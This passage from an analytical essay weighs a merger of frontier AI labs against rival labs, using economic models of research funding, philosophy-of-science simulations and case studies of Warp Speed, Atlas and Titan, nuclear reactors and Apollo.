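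Pre-normalization, a change in where a Transformer applies layer normalization, shows how hard it can be to trace an innovation to its source. Cottier and colleagues credit it to a paper by two Facebook researchers. Nvidia's engineers, who found one form of it crucial for stable training, instead cited OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's BERT. The GPT-2 paper cited an earlier image-recognition design as its inspiration, and Cottier and colleagues found no explicit mention of the technique in the BERT paper. Another group published the most thorough study in 2020. Any of these teams might have come up with the idea if the others hadn't existed.

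Rival labs have since published similar work even closer together. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1 and Moonshot released a report on Kimi k1.5, both reasoning models that relied on reinforcement learning. A month later, the two companies published sparse attention designs within days of each other. The work was not fully independent in either case, because both companies had seen OpenAI's o1 and were trying to handle longer texts.

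Simultaneous discovery weakens the argument that each lab's contribution is irreplaceable. Suppose five labs pursue the same idea independently, and each would need a year on average, with the same chance of success every day. The first lab succeeds after 2.4 months on average, and the next one three months later. Without the winning lab, the idea would have arrived about three months later. If no other lab had been pursuing it, the delay could have been years.

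The revised scaling law looks more like the second kind of case. Many labs had a strong financial interest in the question, yet nobody else published the answer in those 26 months. Another lab may have found it and not published it, which would make DeepMind's contribution less unusual than it looks. Near-simultaneous papers are easier to notice than discoveries that only one lab was looking for, so known cases of simultaneous discovery probably make the labs look more replaceable than they are.

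### What the history implies for a merger

A merger of the frontier labs would have directly affected only a few of the exchanges in the table. Teams in a consolidated program would have shared the decoder-only Transformer or multi-token prediction without waiting for a paper. DeepSeek used multi-token prediction in a major model eight months after Meta published it, so sharing it internally would have saved less than eight months. Ideas from universities and small firms would still have come from outside, and the program's teams could have read about them just as separate labs did.

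The flow of ideas from leading labs to outsiders is more vulnerable to consolidation. EleutherAI largely copied GPT-3's published architecture, and FlashAttention sped up a design that Google had made public. If a program kept its work on a secure site, as Aschenbrenner wants, outsiders would have less to improve on and would find it harder to know which improvements the program needed. Ideas also flow through people who work with the labs. As a student at Carnegie Mellon University, Moonshot co-founder Zhilin Yang worked with Google researchers on the paper that introduced relative position embeddings, one of the 14 innovations credited to Google.

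Newcomers have also mattered by using other people's ideas. OpenAI, founded in 2015, caught up with the training compute of Google's labs within a few years, and GPT-4 held the compute record when Cottier and colleagues published their count. Anthropic started in 2021 with many former OpenAI employees. By 2023 it had trained Claude 2 with an estimated 4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than half the estimate for Google's PaLM 2. Researchers who disagreed with their employer could leave, raise money and scale up a published method. After a merger they could still leave, but they would have few chips to work with if the merged program controlled most of the country's supply.

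Secrecy has already removed part of what made the old system productive. Nearly all the exchanges in the table up to 2022 relied on papers that described a method in detail. Since OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4 in 2023, the leading American labs have been less able to adopt or correct one another's methods. If OpenAI had kept its scaling law secret, DeepMind would not have copied the mistake, but it could not have corrected it for others. The realistic alternatives today are therefore rival labs that work in secret, which have separate chances to be right but share little, and a merged program, which shares its work internally but makes fewer independent judgments. The record from 2014 to 2022 is evidence for open rivalry, which neither alternative offers.

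Open rivalry survives mainly among companies that release their model weights. In five of the table's last six rows, a Chinese company was first to use the idea at scale, which partly reflects who still publishes. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs the techniques in two families of open models and warns that developers tend to cite their own work. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may have originated more innovations since 2023 than all other companies combined, or they may have spent much of their effort rediscovering what DeepSeek published.

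The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind in April 2023 is hard to use as a test of consolidation, because Google now publishes less about its recipes. Before the merger, the two labs accounted for 16 of the 26 innovations in the company count, and one of them corrected an error that the other was still making. Afterwards, they could share results and chips within a single organization. But a new count would miss much of what the merged lab has discovered, so a fall in its published innovations would not be evidence that it had fewer ideas.

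## How one funding authority and many choose differently

An unusual idea needs funding before anyone knows whether it works. In a consolidated program, a researcher whose proposal is rejected has no other lab to ask. With rival labs, a competitor may fund it, as OpenAI in effect did when it scaled up a Transformer design that Google had published. But bad ideas also get more chances at funding, so the comparison depends on how much harm comes from rejecting good ideas and from funding bad ones.

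### Requiring every approval or only one

In 1986 the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared hierarchies, in which every reviewer has to approve a project, with polyarchies, in which any one reviewer can approve it. In a polyarchy, a project that one funder rejects may still get money from another.

Suppose a reviewer approves a good idea 70% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time, and reviewers make their mistakes independently. If two reviewers must both approve, 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of good ideas and 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of bad ones get through. If approval from either one is enough, an idea fails only when both reject it, so 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 91% of good ideas and 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51% of bad ones get through.

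The polyarchy therefore funds 42 more of every 100 good ideas, and 42 more of every 100 bad ones, than the hierarchy does. It is better if *g* × *G* > (1 − *g*) × *L*, where *g* is the share of ideas that are good, *G* is the gain from a good project and *L* is the loss from a bad one. Because these reviewers are equally accurate on good and bad ideas, the same condition determines whether funding every proposal without review would yield a net gain.

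In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz added committees, which approve a project when enough members agree. If two of three reviewers must approve, 78% of good ideas and 22% of bad ones pass, which is better on both counts than a single reviewer. The table shows the total value of 100 proposals when each good project is worth 100.

| Good ideas per 100 | Loss on each bad project | Both of two must approve | Either of two can approve | Two of three must approve |
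|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 908 | 1,412 | 1,395 |
| 20 | 50 | 620 | −220 | 704 |
| 5 | 10 | 160 | −30 | 187 |

When a fifth of the ideas are good, the polyarchy beats the hierarchy if a bad project loses less than 25. When only a twentieth are good, that limit falls to about 5. The committee does well in every row, but it needs more reviews. For 100 ideas, 20 of them good, the hierarchy needs 138 reviews (the second reviewer sees only what the first approved), the polyarchy 162, and the committee 242 if it calls on its third member only to break ties. In the middle row, the hierarchy does better than the committee if a review costs more than about 0.8.

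In AI research, a failed small experiment wastes little chip time, so it makes sense to let any one of many people approve small experiments. A failed final training run can waste hundreds of millions of dollars, and a dangerous model could do far more damage, which strengthens the case for requiring several approvals. If the government could block a training run, as Amodei proposes, each run would need approval from both the lab and the government, even if the labs stayed separate.

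### Several labs, or several funders inside one program

Each lab is itself a hierarchy, in which a new idea usually has to convince more than one manager. If five labs each require two approvals and all five consider an idea, at least one will fund it 97% of the time if it is good and 38% of the time if it is bad. A single program with the same two layers would fund 49% of good ideas and 9% of bad ones. Five fairly strict labs would therefore find nearly all the good ideas and keep out most of the bad ones, but they would also duplicate work. If they review ideas in secret, an average of 2.5 labs will fund the same good idea.

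A consolidated program could copy this arrangement with five internal funders, and could also stop them from paying for the same thing. But whoever sets their budgets can overrule them. Suppose either of two internal funders can approve a project, and a director then reviews everything they approve. The director's review cuts the share of good ideas that get funded from 91% to 64%, and the share of bad ones from 51% to 15%. Even a director who never vetoes a project may influence the funders, because they know the director will decide their budgets next year.

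Rival labs have separate budgets, but their judgments are less independent than assumed in the arithmetic. They hire from one another, read the same papers and test their models on the same benchmarks, and some share investors. Google owns part of Anthropic, its competitor. If the second of two funders copies the first half the time and judges independently the other half, the polyarchy approves 80.5% of good ideas instead of 91%, and 40.5% of bad ones instead of 51%. If the second always copies the first, the approval rates are the same as with one funder.

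A single authority also makes the outcome depend more on who holds the job. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, modeled how decision-makers appoint managers and found that managers' quality varies more over time in a more centralized system. A very capable person at the top improves appointments throughout the organization, and a poor one presumably does similar damage. Suppose every research chief has a 20% chance of being badly wrong about which approach to back. A single program then has a 20% chance that a badly mistaken chief controls its whole budget, and an 80% chance that none of it is misdirected in this way. If five labs' chiefs err independently, there is only a 0.03% chance that all five are badly mistaken, but also only a 33% chance that none are.

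### Why credit-seeking scientists spread out

Philosophers of science have studied a similar problem in universities, where no authority assigns scientists to approaches. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) asked how a "philosopher-monarch" would distribute scientists so that the whole community reached the truth. If every scientist backs the theory with the better evidence, a theory with slightly weaker evidence loses all its researchers. Kitcher thought geology benefited because a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, though du Toit may have been unreasonable to do so when geophysicists seemed to have shown that the necessary forces were impossibly large.

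In Kitcher's main example, chemists want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray images or guess at the structure by building models, and everyone agrees that X-rays are more promising. Kitcher assumes that at most one method will work. In one version, the chance that *n* chemists succeed with a method is *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is the most that any number of chemists could achieve with it and *k* measures how quickly the chance rises as chemists join. At the best split, one more chemist would add the same amount to either method. This means that the number using X-rays should be

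*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*,

where *N* is the total number of chemists, *p*₁ is the limit for X-rays and *p*₂ the limit for model building.

Suppose there are 20 chemists, the limits are 50% for X-rays and 30% for models, and *k* is 0.1. The formula gives 12.6, so 13 chemists should use X-rays and seven should build models. Their chance of success is 51%, compared with 43% if all 20 use X-rays. With only five chemists, all should use X-rays, so dividing them between methods makes more sense in a larger field. Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until enough people work on them. If X-rays needed all the chemists to get close to the 50% limit, dividing them would be a mistake.

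Chemists who cared only about the truth would all choose X-rays, and Kitcher remarks that they would still be working on the problem. Ambition could lead them to divide their effort better. Science gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, a custom known as the priority rule. The philosopher Michael Strevens argued in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that this rule is a way of allocating resources among research programs for society's benefit. A scientist who joins a crowded program competes with more people for credit, so a less promising program with few members can offer a better chance of getting it.

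Suppose everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be first. A chemist who joins 19 others on X-rays has a 2.2% chance of getting the credit, compared with 2.9% for one who builds models alone. Chemists keep switching until 16 are using X-rays and four are building models, which gives the community a 50% chance of success. Competition for credit achieves most of the benefit of splitting up, but leaves too few people on the less promising method. This fits Dasgupta and Maskin's view that scientists choose projects that are too similar.

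If the chemists' beliefs are right, a planner who shares them will do at least as well as the credit system. If the beliefs are wrong, either can do better. Suppose everyone thinks the limit for model building is 10% when it is really 30%. The planner still assigns two chemists to it, and the community's true chance of success is 47%. Credit-seekers with the same belief all choose X-rays, and their chance is 43%. If everyone instead thinks the limit is 30% when it is really 10%, the planner assigns too many chemists to models and the chance is 41%, compared with 43% for the credit-seekers.

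Incentives alone therefore give rivals no consistent advantage over a well-meaning director. Rivals have a clearer advantage when they disagree and some of them are right. A director who believed model building had at most a 5% chance of success would assign nobody to it. Four chemists who rated it more highly, and had their own funding, would work on it and raise the overall chance of success from 43% to 50%. For AI labs, this means independent budgets are useful mainly if the people who control them hold different beliefs.

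### How full sharing can end a search too early

Kitcher and Strevens describe scientists who work on an approach they consider worse because they could win more credit with it. The philosopher Kevin Zollman found that a community can also keep working on several approaches when everyone pursues the one they think is best, if they don't learn all of their colleagues' results.

Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* begins with four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on the treatment they favor, so only the last two test the new one. The new treatment is better, but both tests happen to go slightly against it. Each result had a 40% chance if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse.

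Each bad result multiplies the odds in favor of the new treatment by 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or two-thirds. After the four researchers share both results, their estimates fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. All four now think the new treatment is probably worse, so nobody tests it again. Testing the old treatment provides no information about the new one, so the mistake is permanent. The chance of two bad results is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If the most optimistic researcher had known only her own result, her estimate would have been about 56%, and she would have run another test, which might have corrected the error.

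Zollman then simulated larger groups, using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Each simulation has the following steps.

1. Every researcher starts with a random belief about whether the new method is better. In fact it always is.
2. In each round, researchers test whichever method they think is better.
3. Researchers update their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.
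4. The simulation ends when everybody has abandoned the new method, or when everybody is more than 99.99% sure that it is better.

Zollman simulated each kind of network 10,000 times. Groups in which everybody saw every result were the fastest but also the most likely to settle on the wrong method. Groups arranged in a circle, where people saw only their two neighbors' results, were slower and more reliable. In fully connected groups of six, about four times as many people changed methods after a disappointing round as in the most reliable network of that size. If only one person was still testing the new method, a connected group was almost three times as likely to have nobody testing it in the next round.

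Zollman (2009) opens a later paper with a possible real case, the history of research on peptic ulcers. In 1954 an influential but flawed study convinced researchers that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and most of them concluded that acid caused ulcers. In the early 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the bacterial explanation, which turned out to be right. This case can't show that less communication would have helped, since better checks on the 1954 study might have prevented the mistake.

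### How fragile the effect is

In Zollman's simulations, the old method works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. Reliably detecting that difference would take about two million trials, but detecting an advantage of 2.5 percentage points would take only about 3,000. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reports results from the same model with larger differences. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the circle's advantage over the fully connected group fell below two percentage points when the new method worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%.

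The advantage also shrank in larger groups. When 100 researchers compared methods that worked 50% and 50.1% of the time, the fully connected group found the better one in 99.1% of runs and the circle in all of them. But the circle took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the connected group. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that limiting communication helps only when learning is hard because there are few researchers, each round yields little data and the methods are nearly equal. They never found a case in this model where the connected group was more reliable, so the advantage may persist but be too small to measure.

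Some AI research probably fits these conditions. If an idea shows its benefit only in very large models, only a handful of labs will test it, and only a few times, so one failed run can discourage everybody who hears about it. By contrast, a lab can test a new data filter hundreds of times on small models, so secrecy about it would only slow everyone down. Rosenstock and colleagues warn that nobody knows which real communities resemble the model, so we can't use it to determine which kind of AI research is more common.

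They also point out that it is odd to restrict information when the problem is having too little of it. They would rather keep some researchers testing an unpopular approach, or require stronger evidence before abandoning one, while everyone still shares results. A related simulation by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, in *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature* (2016), supports this. Less connected groups did better when researchers seldom tried the method they thought was worse, but full sharing was better when they tried it more often.

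A single program could order a team to continue with an unpopular approach and share its results, or it could separate teams for a while. The Event Horizon Telescope collaboration separated its teams when it produced the first image of a black hole. Four teams worked in isolation before comparing their pictures. Among rival labs, founders with strong convictions, such as LeCun, can continue with an unpopular approach for as long as their money lasts. A team inside a single program depends on a director who may think the team is wrong.

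### The argument that a single program narrows the search

These models make it possible to state the main argument against consolidation precisely. It has five premises.

1. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which approach will reach the goal.
2. In a single program, one authority controls every budget.
3. That authority would fund fewer distinct approaches than several independent labs would.
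4. People outside the program could not pursue the approaches it turned down.
5. Some of those approaches would have been worth their cost.

If all five are true, a merger would lose something valuable that its savings would have to outweigh.

There is good evidence that experts can't reliably predict which approaches will succeed. The leaders of the Manhattan Project underrated both plutonium and the centrifuge. But uncertainty alone doesn't favor rival labs over a single program, because a sensible director would also divide researchers among several approaches, as Kitcher's monarch does when he is uncertain. Years of bigger Transformers producing better models may also have reduced the uncertainty since 2017. If that evidence persuades every lab, though, they will all be wrong when the trend ends.

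One authority would control every budget in Aschenbrenner's merged project, but not under the US-China commission's proposed contracts unless the labs came to depend on them. Congress could limit the director's power over a merged program by guaranteeing its internal funders' budgets for several years. But Congress could still change its mind, and guaranteed budgets are harder to shift to a team whose findings deserve more money.

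The premise that one authority would fund fewer approaches is the most disputed. Supporters can cite Scherer's observation that parallel efforts inside one organization tend to follow its leaders' views. They can also argue that in a polyarchy, where funders decide independently, an idea needs only one backer. Opponents reply that a single authority should be compared with the labs that exist, nearly all of which build Transformers and work on the same problems. A director can assign a team to an approach that no company would choose, as the Manhattan Project did under Groves when it built two uranium plants at once.

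Kummerfeld and Zollman's simulation, in which scientists left to themselves worked inefficiently, supports the opponents. Viola likewise argues in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (2015) that a good division of labor depends on institutions inside and outside science, not only on an invisible hand. But neither work shows that one institution would choose well. A government could correct the same failure without merging the labs, by funding neglected approaches itself. The dispute is therefore about what real directors do with their freedom, and the record of other state programs is better evidence on that than a simulation.

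If the American labs merged, universities, startups and Chinese companies could still pursue the approaches the merged program rejected, but only with enough chips. If the program took every available GPU, as Aschenbrenner wanted, American outsiders could test only ideas that need little compute. Chinese labs could test ideas that need more, but an American government that merged its labs to stay ahead of China would be unlikely to see their success as a benefit.

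The safety case for consolidation is an objection to the premise that some lost approaches would have been worth pursuing. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, the case for many funders weakens as the loss from a bad project grows, and in AI that loss may include accidents that hurt people outside the lab. If 20 of every 100 proposals are good and worth 100 each, and only one of the 80 bad ones causes a disaster with a loss of 10,000, the average loss per bad project is at least 125, five times the level at which the hierarchy starts to outperform the polyarchy. A government that expects such disasters might accept losing half the good ideas to prevent them. But that result depends on the figure of 10,000, and nobody knows the real one. A veto also works only if the reviewers can recognize a dangerous project in advance, which is at least as hard as recognizing a promising one.

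## How other state programs kept or closed off alternatives

Groves kept several approaches going, but one director's choices are weak evidence of what others would do. Four later cases allow a comparison. In 2020 the US government backed six vaccines against COVID-19 at once. In the 1950s the Air Force developed two long-range missiles in parallel. American power companies built nearly all their nuclear plants around a type of reactor that the Navy had chosen for submarines. In the race to the Moon, NASA picked one landing method after openly debating the options, while rival Soviet design bureaus competed for the same state money.

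### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed was a partnership between the US health and defense departments that began in the spring of 2020. General Perna, who ran its operations, testified in *Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response* (Perna, 2021) that the government wanted two vaccine candidates on each of four platforms. A platform is a way of making vaccines that developers can adapt to a new virus. mRNA vaccines carry genetic instructions for making a viral protein. A second kind delivers instructions inside a harmless virus that cannot reproduce, a third contains the protein itself, and a fourth uses a weakened virus that can still reproduce.

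Funding two candidates on one platform protects a program against one company's mistakes, and funding several platforms protects it against a flaw in any one of them. The earlier invented example gave each approach a 50% chance of being viable and each team on a viable approach a 60% chance of success. With those odds, two teams on each of four approaches would produce at least one success 89% of the time, compared with 94% for eight teams on separate approaches and 50% for eight on the same one.

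To enter the program, a candidate needed good data from animals or early human trials and had to be ready for large trials quickly. Its developer had to be able to make more than 100 million doses by the middle of 2021. These rules favored speed and excluded some workable methods. None of the four platforms used killed virus, for example, although Chinese companies made widely used vaccines that way.

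The program saved time by paying for steps in parallel that companies normally take one after another. Companies prepared sites for the final trials while they were still applying to start the first ones, and the government paid for factories before anyone knew which vaccines worked. Perna also reports that the companies agreed to measure success the same way, so officials could compare the results. Each final trial had 30,000 to 50,000 participants.

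The government eventually supported six candidates on three platforms. The table combines the platforms with figures from *COVID-19* (2022), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

| Company | Platform | First US emergency authorization | Doses ordered by October 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer, with BioNTech | mRNA | December 11, 2020 | 600 million |
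| Moderna | mRNA | December 18, 2020 | 500 million |
| Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) | Virus that cannot reproduce | February 27, 2021 | 100 million |
| AstraZeneca | Virus that cannot reproduce | None by January 2022 | 300 million |
| Novavax | Protein | None by January 2022 | 100 million |
| Sanofi, with GSK | Protein | None by January 2022 | 100 million |

The two mRNA vaccines were authorized a week apart, and more than a year later neither protein vaccine had been authorized. Three pairs are too few to prove anything, but the pattern is what one would expect if candidates on the same platform tend to succeed or lag together. A government that had backed only protein vaccines would have had nothing to distribute in 2021. Not all the late vaccines failed. AstraZeneca and Novavax had both announced final trial results, and other countries used AstraZeneca's vaccine widely.

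GAO found that the two departments had committed at least $29.8 billion by the end of September 2021, including supplies and services as well as doses. About 500 million of the 1.7 billion doses on order, or 29%, were of vaccines that American regulators had not authorized. These orders were one consequence of not knowing in advance which candidates would finish first.

The program also missed some of its forecasts. Its chief scientific adviser, Moncef Slaoui, had predicted a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020, which BioCentury calls about ten times too high. Perna told the Senate that the goal for that date had been tens of millions and companies had delivered more than 20 million.

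Decisions in Warp Speed were less centralized than in the Manhattan Project. Slaoui described Perna to the Pulitzer Center as the ultimate decision-maker, but the companies did the research and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judged the results. Pfizer and BioNTech developed their vaccine without American research money and signed a contract to sell doses if it worked. An international fund, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, had supported nine candidates before Warp Speed began. Like Conant in 1942, officials were therefore choosing among options that others had helped to fund.

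This arrangement is closer to the contracts that the US-China commission recommended for AI than to a merger. The government issued 18 priority ratings under the Defense Production Act, the law that also authorizes the DX rating in the commission's proposal.

### Atlas and Titan

Atlas, the first American intercontinental ballistic missile, grew out of MX-774, a missile project that the Air Force canceled in 1947. The contractor, Convair, continued parts of the research with its own money. Neufeld (1990), an Air Force historian, reports that Convair worked on tanks that depend on internal pressure for their strength and on a warhead that separates from the missile before reentering the atmosphere. The Air Force kept paying for Convair's guidance research. When the Air Force commissioned a new study of long-range missiles in January 1951, Convair already had much of a design.

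In 1954 a committee led by the mathematician John von Neumann urged the Air Force to speed up its missile program, and General Bernard Schriever took charge of a new organization created to do so. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes his authority over the program as virtually absolute for its first five years. He still chose to pay for competing designs.

Atlas lit all its engines on the ground and dropped two in flight, so it never had to start an engine at high altitude. This made it the quickest design to finish, but according to the National Park Service, skeptics feared that the thin-skinned missile would crumple when its powerful engines first fired. In March 1955 Schriever's organization asked permission to develop a second missile with two separate stages and a conventional airframe. The Air Force secretary's office approved in late April, and in October the Martin Company won the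 contract for what became Titan.

Titan was only partly independent of Atlas. Both burned liquid fuel, and Titan's engines and other subsystems generally came from companies the Air Force had already hired as backup suppliers for Atlas, according to a 1964 history in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Titan protected the country if Convair's Atlas airframe failed, but gave less protection against a problem that affected both missiles, such as a warhead that burned up on reentry.

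Critics said Titan doubled the basic cost of the missile effort without adding much to national defense. Trevor Gardner, the Air Force official who had pushed hardest for the missiles, answered that parallel development was insurance against failure and that competition would save time. The dispute resumed whenever money was short. In September 1956 an Air Force council wanted to drop Titan to cut costs. Schriever replied that this could delay Atlas, because the two programs tested subsystems for each other. The council cut a group of 40 Atlas missiles instead. By November Schriever had reduced the missile budget for fiscal year 1958 from $1.672 billion to $1.335 billion, partly by delaying Titan's deployment and canceling one of its engine programs.

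In August 1957 President Eisenhower and the National Security Council lowered Titan's priority while keeping Atlas at the top. Two months later the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and within a day the defense secretary had approved a plan that included four squadrons of Titans. Titan's technical prospects had not changed in that time. Schriever had no rule for what result would end the program, so its survival depended on the budget and on how frightened officials in Washington were.

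The Air Force was also less fond of parallel work when another service was doing it, as organizations tend to be. In 1957 the Pentagon ordered production of both the Air Force's Thor and the Army's Jupiter, two shorter-range missiles. Neufeld reports that Air Force leaders protested against this "dual approach" as inherently wasteful and tried to have Jupiter canceled. They had a case, since a second missile for the same task added too little variety to justify its cost, but the political pressure to keep both was overwhelming.

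A long chain of approvals is especially likely to block an unusual second project. In 1955 a committee cut the number of authorities that reviewed the missile program from 42 to ten. If every authority had to approve a proposal and each had an independent 5% chance of refusing, the proposal would have had a 12% chance of passing all 42 and a 60% chance of passing all ten.

Atlas turned out to need a backup less than people had feared. It lost thrust and tumbled on its first flight in June 1957, but the thin airframe held together until an officer on the ground destroyed the missile. Titan I became operational in April 1962, well after Atlas, and the Air Force had retired both by 1965.

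Titan was valuable mostly for other reasons. Titan II, operational from June 1963, used fuel that could be stored inside the missile, and it could launch from inside its underground silo. The Air Force later made the Titan family into space launchers. The April 1955 directive that authorized a second long-range missile also called for a study of every way to build a shorter-range one. According to the 1964 history, that request made it easier to justify research on solid fuel, which led to Minuteman, a smaller and cheaper missile that soon became the mainstay of the American force. When Minuteman's supporters wanted Titan's funding in 1958, officials decided that Minuteman should prove itself before they abandoned other promising missiles.

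### Light-water reactors

Civilian nuclear power, by contrast, settled on one approach early. A reactor needs a coolant to remove heat, and most designs also need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more atoms. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. Other designs use gas as the coolant and graphite as the moderator, or use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* notes that early in the civilian industry's history, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate.

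The economist Robin Cowan used this history to illustrate technological lock-in in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990). Some technologies get better or cheaper the more people use them, so an early lead can become permanent even if another technology would have been better with as much use. Cowan attributes the lead of light-water reactors largely to the US Navy, which adopted them early and developed them heavily for submarines.

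An invented example shows how sensible buyers can produce this result. The first plant of design A costs 100, and each doubling of the number of plants cuts the cost by 10%, so after 16 plants the next one costs about 65. The first plant of design B would cost 90, and each doubling would cut that by 15%. A company that needs one plant will choose A, and so will every company after it. Yet the fifth B would be cheaper than another A. The first four Bs would together cost about 44 more than four more As. No single buyer would pay that extra 44 to benefit later buyers, but a government or an industry group could.

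The Navy evaluated several reactor technologies for submarines, including pressurized water, helium gas and liquid sodium (Idaho National Laboratory, 2021), and sent two of them to sea. *Nautilus* used pressurized water and sailed under nuclear power in 1955. *Seawolf* used sodium, but its reactor had problems and the Navy soon replaced it with a pressurized-water one. This was a fair test of which reactor suited a submarine. A naval reactor has to be quiet, withstand rolling and shock, and run for years without refueling, but these qualities don't make electricity cheap on land.

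Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor program, also oversaw the first large American nuclear power plant, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. Here too the state was in a hurry, so it adapted a reactor that his team had already designed for an aircraft carrier, which was the fastest option according to the Physics Today opinion article *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design*. The plant was running less than four years after construction began.

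Manufacturers then sold similar plants to electric utilities. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) reports that two companies lost large sums on 14 "turnkey" plants, which they sold complete at a fixed price. The low prices misled many utilities, which then ordered plants without a fixed price. Orders grew so fast that most utilities had committed themselves before the earliest commercial plants had produced real figures for construction and operating costs. Competition between manufacturers therefore did little to separate good designs from bad ones, and private buyers, each with its own budget, closed off the alternatives at least as thoroughly as a government committee might have.

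The weakest part of Cowan's account is the claim that light water was inferior. When he writes that it "is considered inferior", he is reporting an opinion of the alternatives' potential. No other design received comparable investment, so the comparison is between a technology with decades of experience and estimates for technologies without it. *Pressuring light water* accepts his view that factors outside the technology drove the choice, but that can be true even if light water was as good as its rivals.

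Countries that built alternatives to light-water reactors had mixed results. Britain ordered its first full-size advanced gas-cooled plant, Dungeness B, in 1965, but it didn't supply electricity until 1983. Fort St. Vrain, a gas-cooled plant in Colorado, was shut down for much of its short life. France, which had built gas-cooled reactors of its own design, switched to light water at the end of the 1960s. These cases are evidence against the simple claim that the better reactor lost. But Canada's heavy-water reactors have worked well for decades, and the troubled gas-cooled plants were early models, which usually improve with practice. The evidence supports Cowan's explanation of why light water became dominant much better than it supports the claim that the world would have been better off with another design.

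The Atomic Energy Commission paid for most American work on new reactor types, and in 1964 it put Milton Shaw, who had led Rickover's Shippingport team, in charge of reactor development. Shaw concentrated the money on one advanced design, a sodium-cooled reactor that would produce more fuel than it used. In 1973 the commission ended its liquid-fuel reactor program, although a small experimental reactor of that type had run at Oak Ridge from 1965 to 1969. The researchers had no other American sponsor who could pay for the next, larger reactor.

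### The race to the Moon

In May 1961 President Kennedy committed the United States to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. NASA considered three main ways to do it. In direct ascent, one very large rocket would send a whole spacecraft to the Moon's surface and back. In Earth-orbit rendezvous, two or more smaller rockets would launch the parts, and the crew would connect them in Earth orbit. In lunar-orbit rendezvous, the main ship would stay in orbit around the Moon while a small lander went down and came back up to it.

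The third method needed much less weight at launch, because the fuel for the trip home never had to land. Many engineers thought it too dangerous, because nobody had yet joined two spacecraft even in Earth orbit, and a crew that failed to do so at the Moon would die there. John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley center in Virginia, argued for it in meeting after meeting. In November 1961 he bypassed his managers and wrote to Robert Seamans, one of NASA's most senior officials.

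NASA's centers, which had their own staffs and preferences, then argued over the choice. The Houston center, responsible for the spacecraft, came to favor Houbolt's method, lunar-orbit rendezvous. Wernher von Braun's rocket center in Alabama preferred Earth-orbit rendezvous until June 1962, when von Braun surprised his colleagues by telling them he now supported Houbolt's method. NASA announced its choice of that method in July. Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser, continued to object and argued with von Braun about it in front of Kennedy in September, but NASA confirmed the decision in November and hired Grumman to build the lander.

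NASA ruled out the other methods of reaching the Moon on the basis of calculations, more than three years before its first rendezvous in orbit. It could do this because rocket physics lets engineers estimate weights quite well on paper. Keeping a second method would also have meant designing a different spacecraft, and perhaps a different rocket, through to completion. NASA did pay for alternatives on a smaller scale. It had two companies develop competing designs for the engine that lowered the lander to the surface, and chose between them in 1965. Apollo cost about $25 billion, and the first crew landed in July 1969.

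In the Soviet Union, which had no equivalent of NASA, design bureaus built around powerful chief designers competed for the favor of ministers and party leaders. Sergei Korolev's bureau had launched Sputnik and the first man in space, and it wanted to go to the Moon with a new rocket called the N1. Vladimir Chelomei, whose bureau employed Nikita Khrushchev's son, had his own rockets and lunar plans, and so did Mikhail Yangel. When the leadership approved a landing in August 1964, three years after Kennedy's speech, it gave the landing to Korolev and a separate flight around the Moon to Chelomei.

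Korolev also lost his best engine supplier because of the rivalry. Valentin Glushko, the leading Soviet designer of rocket engines, wanted to use toxic fuels that can be stored at ordinary temperatures, while Korolev insisted on kerosene and liquid oxygen. Glushko refused to build the engines Korolev wanted, so Korolev turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, whose bureau made aircraft engines and had little experience with rockets. Kuznetsov's engines were fairly small, so the N1 needed 30 of them in its first stage. The Soviet Union never built a stand to test the whole stage on the ground. All four launches between 1969 and 1972 failed, and the leadership stopped the program in 1974.

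The division of effort was probably one cause of the Soviet failure, but its effect is hard to isolate because the Soviet Union also started late and spent less, and Korolev died in January 1966. The bureaus' competition also produced hardware of lasting value. Chelomei's Proton rocket flew for more than half a century. Kuznetsov's staff stored the canceled program's improved engines instead of scrapping them, and an American company launched a rocket with refurbished ones in 2013.

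Unlike competing companies, these rival bureaus all depended on the same state budget, so a designer could win by getting another's project reduced. The bureaus had some of the disadvantages of rivalry, such as secrecy and repeated work, without the independent money that lets a company persist with an idea others reject. A consolidated AI program could end up in the same position if its leaders divided its compute among hostile internal teams.

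### What separated the cases

| Program | Main options | Who decided | End of the alternatives | Public cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
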